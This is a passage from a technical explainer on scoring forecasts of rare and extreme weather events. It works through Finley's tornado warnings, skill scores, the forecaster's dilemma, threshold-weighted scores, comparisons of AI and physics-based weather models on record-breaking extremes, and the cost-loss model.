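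The logarithmic score has the opposite fault, because a few cases can dominate it. One flood gives the human an extra penalty of 2.3 points, and each dry day offsets only 0.0009, so it takes about 2,560 dry days to make up for one flood. If the human had said one in a million, the extra penalty for a single flood would have been 6.9. These penalties reflect how improbable the forecaster said the flood was, not how much harm it did, so they would be the same for a flooded meadow and a flooded hospital. The score suits someone who needs small probabilities to be right to within a factor of about two.

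A short record can mislead on either score. The chance of no flood in 1,000 days is 37%, and without a flood the human's forecasts would have the better average on both scores.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The argument about how to score rare events began with tornado warnings. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing forecasts, usually twice a day, of whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results for March to May:

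| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives |

These numbers agree with the monthly counts in Finley's paper. He reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which for the whole period is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after the paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. A supervisor who struck out all 100 of Finley's tornado warnings would have raised the percentage correct by 1.6 points while depriving the public of the 28 warnings that were right.

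Three other scores avoid this result. Here *a* is the number of hits, *b* the number of false alarms, *c* the number of misses, *d* the number of correct negatives and *n* the total.

- The critical success index, *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), leaves out the correct negatives. Finley's is 28/123, or 22.8%.
- The Heidke score is the skill score for accuracy, with random warnings issued at the same rate as the baseline. Random warnings would have given Finley about 2,655.6 correct forecasts, so his score is (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6), or 35.5%. The 61% skill in the rain example was also a Heidke score.
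- The Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, *a* / (*a* + *c*) − *b* / (*b* + *d*). Finley's is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 52.3%.

The false alarm rate in the Peirce score is the share of quiet cases that had a warning. It is only 2.6% for Finley's forecasts, whereas their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, is 72%.

C. S. Peirce, the logician and philosopher, proposed his score in November 1884. Murphy explains that Peirce imagined an infallible forecaster making some of the predictions and a person guessing at random making the rest, and measured success by the infallible forecaster's share. Finley's hit rate and false alarm rate would result if the infallible forecaster handled 52.3% of cases and the guesser issued warnings at random in 5.5% of the others.

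Never forecasting a tornado scores zero on all three. The share of warnings that were hits varied widely by month and forecast length, which the pooled table doesn't show. In the eight-hour forecasts, 6 of 43 warnings were hits in March, 11 of 25 in April and 8 of 10 in May. In the 16-hour forecasts for May, 3 of 22 were hits. Finley said that his tornado reports, which came from more than 800 stations, were incomplete, so some of his false alarms may have been hits and some of his correct negatives may have been misses.

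### Ten more warnings

Suppose a colleague had reviewed Finley's "no tornado" forecasts and changed ten of them to warnings, three of which were hits. The table would then have 31 hits, 79 false alarms, 20 misses and 2,673 correct negatives. The last column below gives the chance of a hit that one extra warning needs to raise each score, starting from Finley's original table.

| Score | Finley | With ten more warnings | Break-even chance of a hit |
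|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.5% | 50% |
| Critical success index | 22.8% | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Heidke | 35.5% | 36.9% | 18.9% |
| Peirce | 52.3% | 57.9% | 1.8% |

Accuracy falls because the colleague corrected three wrong forecasts but made seven right ones wrong. The other scores rise because three hits in ten is above their break-even points. With one hit in ten, the critical success index and the Heidke score would also have fallen, but the Peirce score would still have risen.

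Each break-even point implies how many false alarms a hit is worth. For accuracy, the number is one. For the critical success index and the Heidke score, it is a little over four here, but it depends on how well the forecaster was already doing. If the critical success index were 60%, extra warnings would need at least a 37.5% chance of a hit (0.6/1.6) to avoid lowering the score. For the Peirce score, the number is 54, since a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752. None of these numbers is based on the cost of a warning or the damage a tornado does, so none of the scores can show whether the ten warnings were worth issuing.

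The Peirce break-even of 1.8% equals the base rate because, as Baggio and Muzy note, a forecaster whose probabilities are reliable gets the highest Peirce score by warning whenever the probability exceeds the base rate. For Finley, this would have meant warning whenever the chance of a tornado was above 1 in 55.

Meteorologists and philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that the Peirce score is the only adequate one in the literature for events that are both rare and severe. They require a score to meet three conditions. It must correct for chance. It must take what happened as the standard for judging forecasts, because a forecaster can change the number of warnings but not the number of tornadoes. It must also count a miss as worse than a false alarm.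 The formulas for the critical success index and the Heidke score treat the two errors alike, so swapping *b* and *c* doesn't change either score.

To illustrate the third condition, Ebert and Milne compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The Heidke score is 0.619 for both, while the Peirce score is 0.823 for the first and 0.498 for the second. The comparison is imperfect because the first forecaster faced 6 events and the second 10, so they cannot have been forecasting the same days, but the point about the formula is correct.

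JWGFVR takes the opposite view, that the Peirce score gives undue weight to the hit rate for rare events and may be more useful for frequent ones. Ebert and Milne accept that the score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, and that how many is too many depends on the kind of event and perhaps on the public's trust. They also concede that the weighting would be a drawback for events that are severe but very common. This seems to weaken their case, because if misses matter more due to the harm they do, the weight should depend on the harm. The Peirce score's weight depends on the base rate instead, which is sensible only when rarity and harm happen to match. A tornado ten times as rare would justify ten times as many false alarms, even if it were no more dangerous.

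The choice of score affects which warning threshold looks best. Ebert and Milne discuss results that Heierli and colleagues published in 2004 for an avalanche model. The model compares the current day with the most similar past days and warns if at least *k* of them had avalanches. The Peirce score was highest at *k* = 2 in the Swiss data and 3 in the Scottish data, while the Heidke score was highest at 3 and 5, respectively. Accuracy kept rising or levelled off as *k* increased, so choosing *k* by accuracy would mean warning rarely or, in the Swiss case, never. In the Swiss data, no more than 30% of warnings were correct at any value of *k*.

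### As the base rate goes to zero

Events can become rarer in two ways, and the scores respond differently. The first is that the same kind of event happens less often while the forecaster's ability stays the same. If Finley's 51 tornadoes had been spread over 28,030 forecasts instead of 2,803, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, he would still have had 28 hits and 23 misses, but about 732 false alarms. His critical success index would have fallen from 22.8% to 3.6% and his Heidke score from 35.5% to 6.6%, while his Peirce score would have stayed at 52.3%.

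Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a score independent of the base rate if it can be calculated from the hit rate and false alarm rate alone. They compare this with medical screening, where the chance that a test detects a disease in someone who has it does not depend on how many other people have it. When such a score changes from one year to the next, the forecasting has changed, not just the number of events. Of the three scores, only the Peirce score meets this definition. But it leaves out a difference that would be noticeable to an official who has to respond to 760 warnings for 28 tornadoes.

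The base rate also depends partly on the chosen size of the forecast regions. Ebert and Milne describe a "scope problem": warnings for large regions are less informative, but events are much rarer in small ones. Finley could have raised his base rate by merging his 18 districts into a few larger regions, or lowered it by forecasting for single counties. Either change would probably have altered his critical success index a lot.

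The second way is to make the definition of the event more extreme, for example by raising a rainfall threshold from 5 mm to 20 mm. This changes the forecasting problem, and in practice the hit rate falls too. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) work out how the common scores then change, assuming that the number of warnings stays roughly proportional to the number of events and that the hit rate falls as a power of the base rate.

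For example, a forecaster might issue as many warnings as there are events, and detect 10% of events that happen once in 100 cases but only 1% of those that happen once in 10,000.

| Score | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 99.98% |
| Critical success index | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Heidke and Peirce (equal here) | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Odds ratio | 12 | 102 |

Accuracy approaches 100% for every forecaster, even one who warns at random, and the next three scores approach zero for almost every forecaster. These limits therefore can't be used to tell who is the better forecaster. The odds ratio, *ad* / *bc*, increases without limit for any forecaster whose hit rate falls more slowly than that of random warnings, so the same record seems to show both rising and falling skill. Stephenson and colleagues explain that the scores measure different aspects of the forecasts and can move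 in opposite directions.

The odds ratio is also easy to misread. Finley's is 45, which means the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a warning as after no warning. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, instead gives 45 as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm, which were actually 28 to 72.

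### The extremal dependence indices

Stephenson and colleagues proposed a score that measures how quickly the hits disappear as the event becomes rarer. If the base rate is *p*, a perfect forecaster's hits make up a share *p* of all cases. Someone who issues the same number of warnings at random has hits in only *p*² of them. The extreme dependency score places a forecaster between the two:

EDS = 2 ln *p* / ln (*a* / *n*) − 1

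The score is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for random warnings. For the invented forecaster, hits are one in 1,000 cases at the first threshold and one in 1,000,000 at the second. The forecaster detects far fewer of the rarer events, but the score is 0.33 at both thresholds because hits decline as a constant power of the base rate.

They tried it on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, from 1998 to 2003. As the threshold rose, the score settled near 0.65 for the UK Met Office's model and 0.35 for persistence. Above 10 mm, the two were hard to tell apart by accuracy. The result suggests that the model had real skill with heavy rain, which the usual scores had hidden because they shrank towards zero.

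The score has serious faults, some of which its inventors pointed out. It uses only hits and misses, so false alarms don't lower it. Someone who warned of a tornado every time would score a perfect 1, while Finley scored 0.74. Ferro and Stephenson add that the score depends on the base rate. In their example, a forecaster with a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5% scores 0.59 when the base rate is 10% and 0.34 when it is 30%.

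They also say users should calculate it only after recalibrating the forecasts, which means adjusting the warning threshold until there are as many warnings as events. That is reasonable for comparing two rainfall models but less suitable for judging a person's corrections, because the public received the original warnings. Stephenson and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with tornado warnings, which are known to be too frequent and are assessed by people at face value.

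Ferro and Stephenson's replacement, the extremal dependence index, brings the false alarms back. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, it is

EDI = (ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*)

Warning at random gives *H* = *F* and a score of zero, however often the person warns. The index does not depend on the base rate, and it approaches a useful value as events become very rare. For the invented forecaster, it is 0.34 at the first threshold and 0.33 at the second. A symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms in 1 − *H* and 1 − *F*, so swapping the labels "event" and "no event" does not change the score. Finley scores 0.72 on EDI and 0.75 on SEDI, and his colleague's ten warnings raise these to 0.75 and 0.79.

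Ferro and Stephenson say that both indices overcome the faults of the first score and are harder to hedge. However, adding a warning to Finley's table raises EDI if the warning's chance of a hit is above about 6%, which allows nearly 16 false alarms for each hit. This threshold is stricter than the Peirce score's but no more closely related to anyone's costs. Both indices also approach a perfect score as the false alarm rate *F* approaches zero with the hit rate held fixed, even if the forecaster detects only one event in 50. With no false alarms at all, they are undefined because the formula includes the logarithm of *F*.

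Another objection is that the rate at which hits disappear is not what most users need to know. Two forecasters can have the same rate of decline even if one detects twice as many events at every threshold. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that a user interested in a particular base rate needs two numbers, one for the level of the hit rate and one for its decline.

A better formula also cannot make up for a shortage of events. Finley's hit rate of 55% is based on only 51 tornadoes, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way if the tornadoes are treated as independent. That uncertainty carries over to any score calculated from the hit rate.

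Zhao and colleagues compared 17 scores for yes-or-no forecasts, including all of these, and chose a different one as their main measure. It is based on the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible warning threshold. The skill score is twice the area under the curve, minus one, so random forecasts get zero. They found it relatively insensitive to how rare the extremes were, and it doesn't require choosing a probability at which to warn.

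This makes it a good way to compare two sources of probabilities, but less useful for scoring a forecaster who changes a "no" to a "yes", because such a change gives a single point on the diagram instead of a curve. The curve is also the same whether the probabilities are reliable or all ten times too high, as long as their order is unchanged. A human who corrected that overstatement would make the forecasts much better without changing the curve.

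## Judging forecasts on extreme cases without rewarding exaggeration

An average over all days can bury the rare ones, so it is tempting to score only the days when the extreme happened. Unfortunately, this rewards exaggeration. Suppose that on certain days the true chance of a flood is 10%. One forecaster says 10% every time and another always says 90%. Their average Brier scores are:

| | Flood days only | All days |
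|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The second forecaster looks far better on flood days because the score leaves out the nine days in ten without a flood. Always forecasting 100% would earn a perfect score of zero. The logarithmic score doesn't help, since its penalty on flood days is 0.11 for the second forecaster and 2.30 for the first.

Reviews of human corrections can also reward exaggeration. If the automated system gives a 10% chance of flooding and a human raises it to 90% every time, reviews held only after floods will show that the human improved every forecast. Reviewing only the days when an automated temperature forecast was at least 10 degrees too warm has the same flaw, since it favours anyone who lowers every forecast.

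In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem and pointed out that the public tends to judge forecasts only after a disaster. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012, and the scientists won their final acquittal in 2015.

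### Why selecting by outcome fails

The argument of Lerch and colleagues has four steps:

1. A score should be proper, so that honest forecasts do best on average.
2. Scoring only the outcomes at or above a threshold *r* ranks forecasters in the same order as keeping every case and multiplying its penalty by a weight *w*(*y*), which is 1 if the outcome *y* reaches *r* and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. If *g*(*y*) is the true probability density, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is no longer *g* but *f*(*y*) = *w*(*y*) *g*(*y*) / ∫ *w*(*z*) *g*(*z*) d*z*.
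4. With the weight from step 2, *f* is the part of *g* above the threshold, scaled up to a total of 100%. Forecasters therefore do best by claiming that the extreme is certain.

Suppose the true chances are 90% for less than 20 mm of rain, 8% for 20–50 mm and 2% for more. If only days with at least 20 mm are scored, the best-scoring forecast is 0%, 80% and 20%. This keeps the correct 4:1 ratio between the two heavier categories, but it puts the chance of at least 20 mm at 100% every day, when the true chance is 10%.

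The third step is a theorem, so the first is the easiest to dispute. Selecting by outcome also favours forecasts that run high by accident, as a simulation in the same paper demonstrates, so the problem applies to computer models even if they don't respond to incentives by adjusting their forecasts to please a reviewer.

In the simulation, each observation is the sum of a predictable signal with variance 1/3 and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and forecasts it. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts the long-run average of zero. The "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives their errors over all 10,000 cases and over the highest 5%, which are those above 1.64.

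| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all | Highest 5% | Mean squared error, all | Highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the extreme cases. Observations above 1.64 average about 2.06, and most of that is usually positive noise. The signal in those cases averages only a third of the observation, or 0.69, so the perfect forecast is too low by about 1.4, while the extremist is too high by about 1.1. Even the best possible forecast will therefore be too low, on average, on days chosen because they turned out high.

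Lerch and colleagues note that the perfect forecaster beats the extremist even on the extreme cases when the signal is strong enough. Under squared error, adding 2.5, as the extremist does, improves the score on those cases only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance. Smaller exaggerations can still help in more predictable systems. With 10% noise, adding anything up to about 0.4 would improve the score on the highest 5% of cases.

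The same reversal occurred in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, covering 106 quarters from 1985 to mid-2011. The paper compares four statistical models. The simplest predicts each variable from its own recent values and assumes that the typical size of surprises stays constant. Another lets its coefficients and the typical size of surprises drift over time. The extreme quarters are those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the total. The table gives logarithmic scores, calculated from the probability density at the observed value.

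| | Fixed model, all quarters | Drifting model, all quarters | Fixed, extreme quarters | Drifting, extreme quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 quarter ahead | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| Growth, 4 quarters ahead | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.01 | 3.32 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter ahead | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters ahead | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

In every row, the drifting model does better than the fixed model over all quarters but worse over the extreme ones. A likely reason is that the fixed model usually forecast a wider range of outcomes, which reduces the penalty for surprises. Even more oddly, all four models seemed to predict inflation in the extreme quarters better a year ahead than one quarter ahead. Only about 11 quarters count as extreme for each variable, so chance may have contributed to these results.

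### Choosing the cases before the outcome

Reviewers can safely select cases by the forecast instead, or by anything else known when it was issued. If a forecaster is well calibrated, floods follow 10% of their 10% forecasts, and this remains true if a reviewer looks only at those forecasts. Selecting this way also exposes exaggeration, because floods would follow only 10% of the second forecaster's 90% forecasts.

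To review a human's boldest corrections, an office could take every day on which the human changed the temperature forecast by more than 5 degrees, whether the change helped or hurt. Leaving out days with no change would do no harm, because the human's error equals the baseline's on those days. For errors like Seattle's with low cloud, the office could instead take every day on which low cloud looked likely beforehand, whether or not the forecast went wrong.

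The reviewer should select cases using both the human's forecasts and the system's. For flood warnings, this means including every day on which either one issued a warning. Reviewing only the days with a human warning would leave out the days on which the human cancelled an automated warning, even if a flood followed.

### Threshold-weighted scores

The other solution is to keep every case but give more weight to some values of the forecast quantity. The usual starting point is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole probability distribution. At each value *z*, it takes the Brier penalty for the forecast that the outcome will be *z* or lower, and it adds up these penalties over all values. The threshold-weighted version multiplies each penalty by a weight:

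twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome *y* will be at most *z*, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if *y* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. For high extremes, the weight is usually 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The score stays proper because the weight depends on *z*, not on the outcome.

Suppose the threshold is 35°C, and the day's high has a true 10% chance of being 40°C and a 90% chance of being 30°C. One forecaster states these chances and another reverses them, giving 40°C a 90% chance. For the first forecaster, *F*(*z*) is 0.9 between 35 and 40. If the high is 40°C, the penalty is 5 × (0.9 − 0)² = 4.05. If it is 30°C, the penalty is 5 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.05.

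| | High of 40°C | High of 30°C | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 40°C a 10% chance | 4.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Gives 40°C a 90% chance | 0.05 | 4.05 | 3.65 |

The exaggerated forecast now scores worse because the cooler days count against it. The score also measures intensity. If the high were 43°C, which neither forecaster thought possible, each would lose another 3 points. But *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), which applies the score to an AI weather model, explains that there is no penalty when both the forecast and the outcome are below the threshold. A forecast of 30°C made with complete certainty would score a perfect zero on a day that reached only 22°C, so an office also needs an ordinary score.

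In the simulation, with a threshold of 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The extremist ranks last again, but the first two score almost the same because most cases are far from the threshold and add very little to the average. In the US data, the drifting model ranks first again on most of the weighted scores.

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for forecasts that give a single number. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, supplied one by splitting ordinary scores into parts that cover different ranges of outcomes. For squared error, with forecast *x*, outcome *y* and threshold *t*, the upper part is

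(*y* − *t*)₊² − (*x* − *t*)₊² − 2(*y* − *x*)(*x* − *t*)₊

where the subscript means that negative values become zero. With a threshold of 35°C, a forecast of 33°C for a day that reaches 37°C has a penalty of 4. A forecast of 37°C for a day that reaches 33°C has a penalty of 12. Ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases, but the upper part penalises the false alarm three times as much as the miss. That is the price of rewarding forecasters for giving the average of what they expect, and it could be the wrong way round for someone who mainly fears a miss.

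Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, mention a case in which meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error. This score penalizes false alarms heavily, so the meteorologists are unlikely to have scored better simply by forecasting more extremes.

### What average scores miss in the tails

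Threshold-weighted scores become unreliable if the threshold is so high that almost no observations reach it. In a summer without a day above 35°C, a forecaster who gave such heat no chance would get a perfect score of zero and beat one who correctly gave it 10%. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 observations from a distribution with frequent extremes. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests using the weighted scores stopped detecting the better forecast and increasingly favored one that understated the chance of extremes. In their other experiments, the weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad.

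More data would not remove every difficulty, because two forecasts with very different far tails can have almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* by mixing a small share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. As that share shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches the best possible value, but the heavy-tailed distribution still determines the mixture's far tail.

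Suppose the true chance that a storm causes more than *z* million dollars of damage is e^(−*z*). A forecaster gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to one in which that chance is 1/*z*² for values of *z* above 1. The expected CRPS gets worse by less than one part in a million, yet the forecast overstates the chance of damage above $20 million by a factor of about 1,200.

The theorem concerns the shape of the tail far beyond the data. A Brier score can still test forecasts of the probability of exceeding a particular level, such as 35°C, if there are enough cases.

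### AI weather models and record-breaking days

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI weather models can predict conditions beyond those in their training data. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

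A record here is a value beyond anything in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells at once.

Across all the 2020 data, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, while Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The result was the same in 2018, and when Zhang and colleagues scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference data as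 HRES.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. The models forecast too low for hot records and too high for cold ones, as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. HRES had almost constant errors for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

We would expect some growth of this kind even from a perfect forecaster. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast falls short by two-thirds of the observation on average, so its shortfall also grows in proportion to the observation. HRES showed much less growth on similar cases, which is better evidence for a cap.

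Zhang and colleagues were aware of the forecaster's dilemma and made two checks. First, they measured both how many records each model caught and how many of its record forecasts came true, which takes false alarms into account. HRES did better at every lead time. Second, they selected cases by the forecast, using only those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases.

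The second check is weaker than it looks because it includes only cases in which both models predicted a record. This leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone, and these would count most against a model that forecasts too many records. Including cases in which either model predicted a record would have been a harder test for HRES.

### The same records under other scores

Later in the year, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the ranking depends on which score is used. It compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records set in 2022. All four started from the same data, which also served as the reference.

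When only the record cases counted, HRES generally had the lowest squared error, as before. Under the threshold-weighted squared error, it was clearly the worst of the four at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. Their miss rates and false alarm ratios for heat explain the reversal. Converted into numbers per 100 records that occurred, and rounded, they are:

| Model | Records forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
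|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms, more than three for each extra hit. Scoring only the records that occurred ignores these false alarms, whereas the threshold-weighted squared error penalizes them heavily. False alarms accounted for 86% of HRES's heat penalty on that score. Someone who considers a missed record ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer HRES to Aurora as they stand, though lowering the forecast temperature at which Aurora triggers a warning might work better still.

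According to Biegert and colleagues, the AI models' forecasts are cautious because training to minimise average error favours smooth forecasts, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather.

This can explain why HRES forecasts more records, but not why its squared error on record days is lower. If the perfect forecaster in the simulation issued a random draw from the possible outcomes instead of their average, its forecasts would fall short on extreme days by the same average amount, but their squared error would be higher, at about 2.79 instead of 2.12. HRES must therefore have some other advantage on record days, unless the AI models' forecasts fall below even the true average. For heat, part of the advantage is probably that HRES forecasts too many records. The reference data are also closely linked to HRES, which may favour it slightly, according to the paper. The AI models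 may also be failing to extrapolate.

A forecast that is regularly too low can still contain useful information. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities, based on the outcomes of similar forecasts, and scored these with the threshold-weighted CRPS. On monthly records in 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. The conversion used the same data as the scoring, so the result measures what the forecasts could achieve after ideal recalibration. On the 2022 records, the same method produced a more mixed ranking, and HRES was ahead at short lead times.

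According to the paper, a forecaster who knows that extreme heat has often followed similar forecasts can recognize a real risk of it even when the model's forecast is below the warning level.

### Newer probabilistic models

Zhang and colleagues tested an older kind of AI model that gives one value for each place and time. They expected newer models, which produce many possible outcomes, to have similar trouble with records because the training data are the same. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of the newer models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat in 2022. Their baseline was the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points.

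For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. A statistical correction of the ensemble, fitted to its past errors in each grid cell, improved the score by 14%. So these newer models do not seem to share the older models' weakness on records, at least for heat.

The study also counted the records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble. These made up 39–45% of records for the physics-based ensemble, 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9–16% for the statistically corrected ensemble. Because the count includes only days on which a record occurred, it makes the statistical correction seem as good as the AI models, even though the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. The number of records that occurred was only 72% of the number its probabilities implied, compared with about 97% for WeatherNext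 2.

The ranking also depends on which dataset is used to identify records. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the European Centre's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI models were clearly ahead when judged against the operational analysis, which had been used in their training, but that results were mixed against ERA5. The AI models were ahead again when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7–19% better than the physics-based ensemble's at lead times of three to three and a half days.

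This evidence covers one variable in one year, and neither this study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues included human forecasters. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical correction is only a stand-in for what weather services do, which includes having meteorologists adjust the forecasts.

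## From accuracy to the cost of being wrong

Squared error and the Peirce score weight mistakes without regard to what they cost anyone. The cost-loss model uses one user's costs to calculate which forecasts would have saved that user money. Meteorologists have used versions of it since the early twentieth century, and Richardson explains it in *Predictability and economic value*, written at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

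### The cost-loss model

A user faces an event that would cause a loss *L*, and can prevent the loss by paying a cost *C* beforehand. The expense on a single occasion is:

| | Event occurs | No event |
|---|---|---|
| User protects | *C* | *C* |
| User does not protect | *L* | 0 |

If the event has probability *q*, protecting costs *C* whether or not the event happens, while not protecting costs *qL* on average. Protecting is cheaper on average when *qL* > *C*, so the user should protect whenever *q* exceeds the cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*.

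Suppose frost would destroy $40,000 worth of blossom and heating the orchard for a night costs $1,000. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.025, so the grower should heat the orchard whenever the chance of frost is above 2.5%. At exactly 2.5%, the heating is wasted on 39 nights out of 40 and the grower still breaks even.

Richardson lists ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These are only four examples, but he says general economic considerations also suggest that low ratios are more common than high ones.

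Richardson relaxes the basic model's assumptions that protection always works and that the user cares only about average expense. If protection prevents only part of the loss, the ratio becomes the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, so a grower whose heaters save half the blossom should wait until the chance of frost reaches 5%. A risk-averse grower, whose business might not survive losing a whole crop, would act at a lower probability than the ratio implies.

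### What ten extra tornado warnings are worth

A user who follows the warnings spends *C* on each one, whether it is a hit or a false alarm, and loses *L* on each miss. Finley's 100 tornado warnings and 23 misses would have cost this user 100*C* + 23*L*. His imagined colleague's ten extra warnings, three of them hits, would have changed the total to 110*C* + 20*L*. The correction adds 10*C* and removes 3*L*, so it lowers the total only where *C*/*L* is below 0.3.

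Whether the warnings are worth following at all is a separate matter. A user without forecasts would either always protect, at 2,803*C*, or never protect, at 51*L*, whichever is cheaper. Perfect forecasts would cost 51*C*. Richardson's relative value is the saving from the forecasts as a share of the saving from perfect ones:

relative value = (expense without forecasts − expense with forecasts) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts)

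The table gives the relative value of Finley's forecasts before and after the correction. The last column shows a worse correction, in which only one of the ten new warnings is a hit.

| Cost-loss ratio | Finley | Ten more warnings, three hits | Ten more warnings, one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 25% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 47% | 53% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.5 | −86% | −94% | −102% |

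Finley's forecasts save money only for ratios between about 0.009 and 0.28, so a user with a ratio of 0.5 should ignore the warnings. Both corrections harm that user only if they follow the warnings anyway. The one-hit correction is harder to judge, because it helps a user with a ratio of 0.05 and harms one with a ratio of 0.2, and both have good reason to follow the warnings.

The model also clarifies the disagreement about the Peirce score. Richardson shows that relative value peaks for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, where it equals the Peirce score. For Finley's forecasts, the peak is 52%, at a ratio of 1.8%. The Peirce score counts a hit as worth 54 false alarms, which is right for a user with that ratio but favors warnings too much for anyone with a higher one. The percentage correct suits a user with a ratio of 0.5, for whom a miss and a false alarm waste the same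 amount.

A yes-or-no warning gives every user the same answer, whatever their cost–loss ratio. Richardson's example is the European Centre's single forecast of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day, issued five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. Users with ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. Probabilities from the Centre's ensemble were worth more to every user, because each could choose the probability at which to act. A forecaster who suspects that an automated "no" is wrong may therefore help more people by publishing a higher probability than by switching to "yes".

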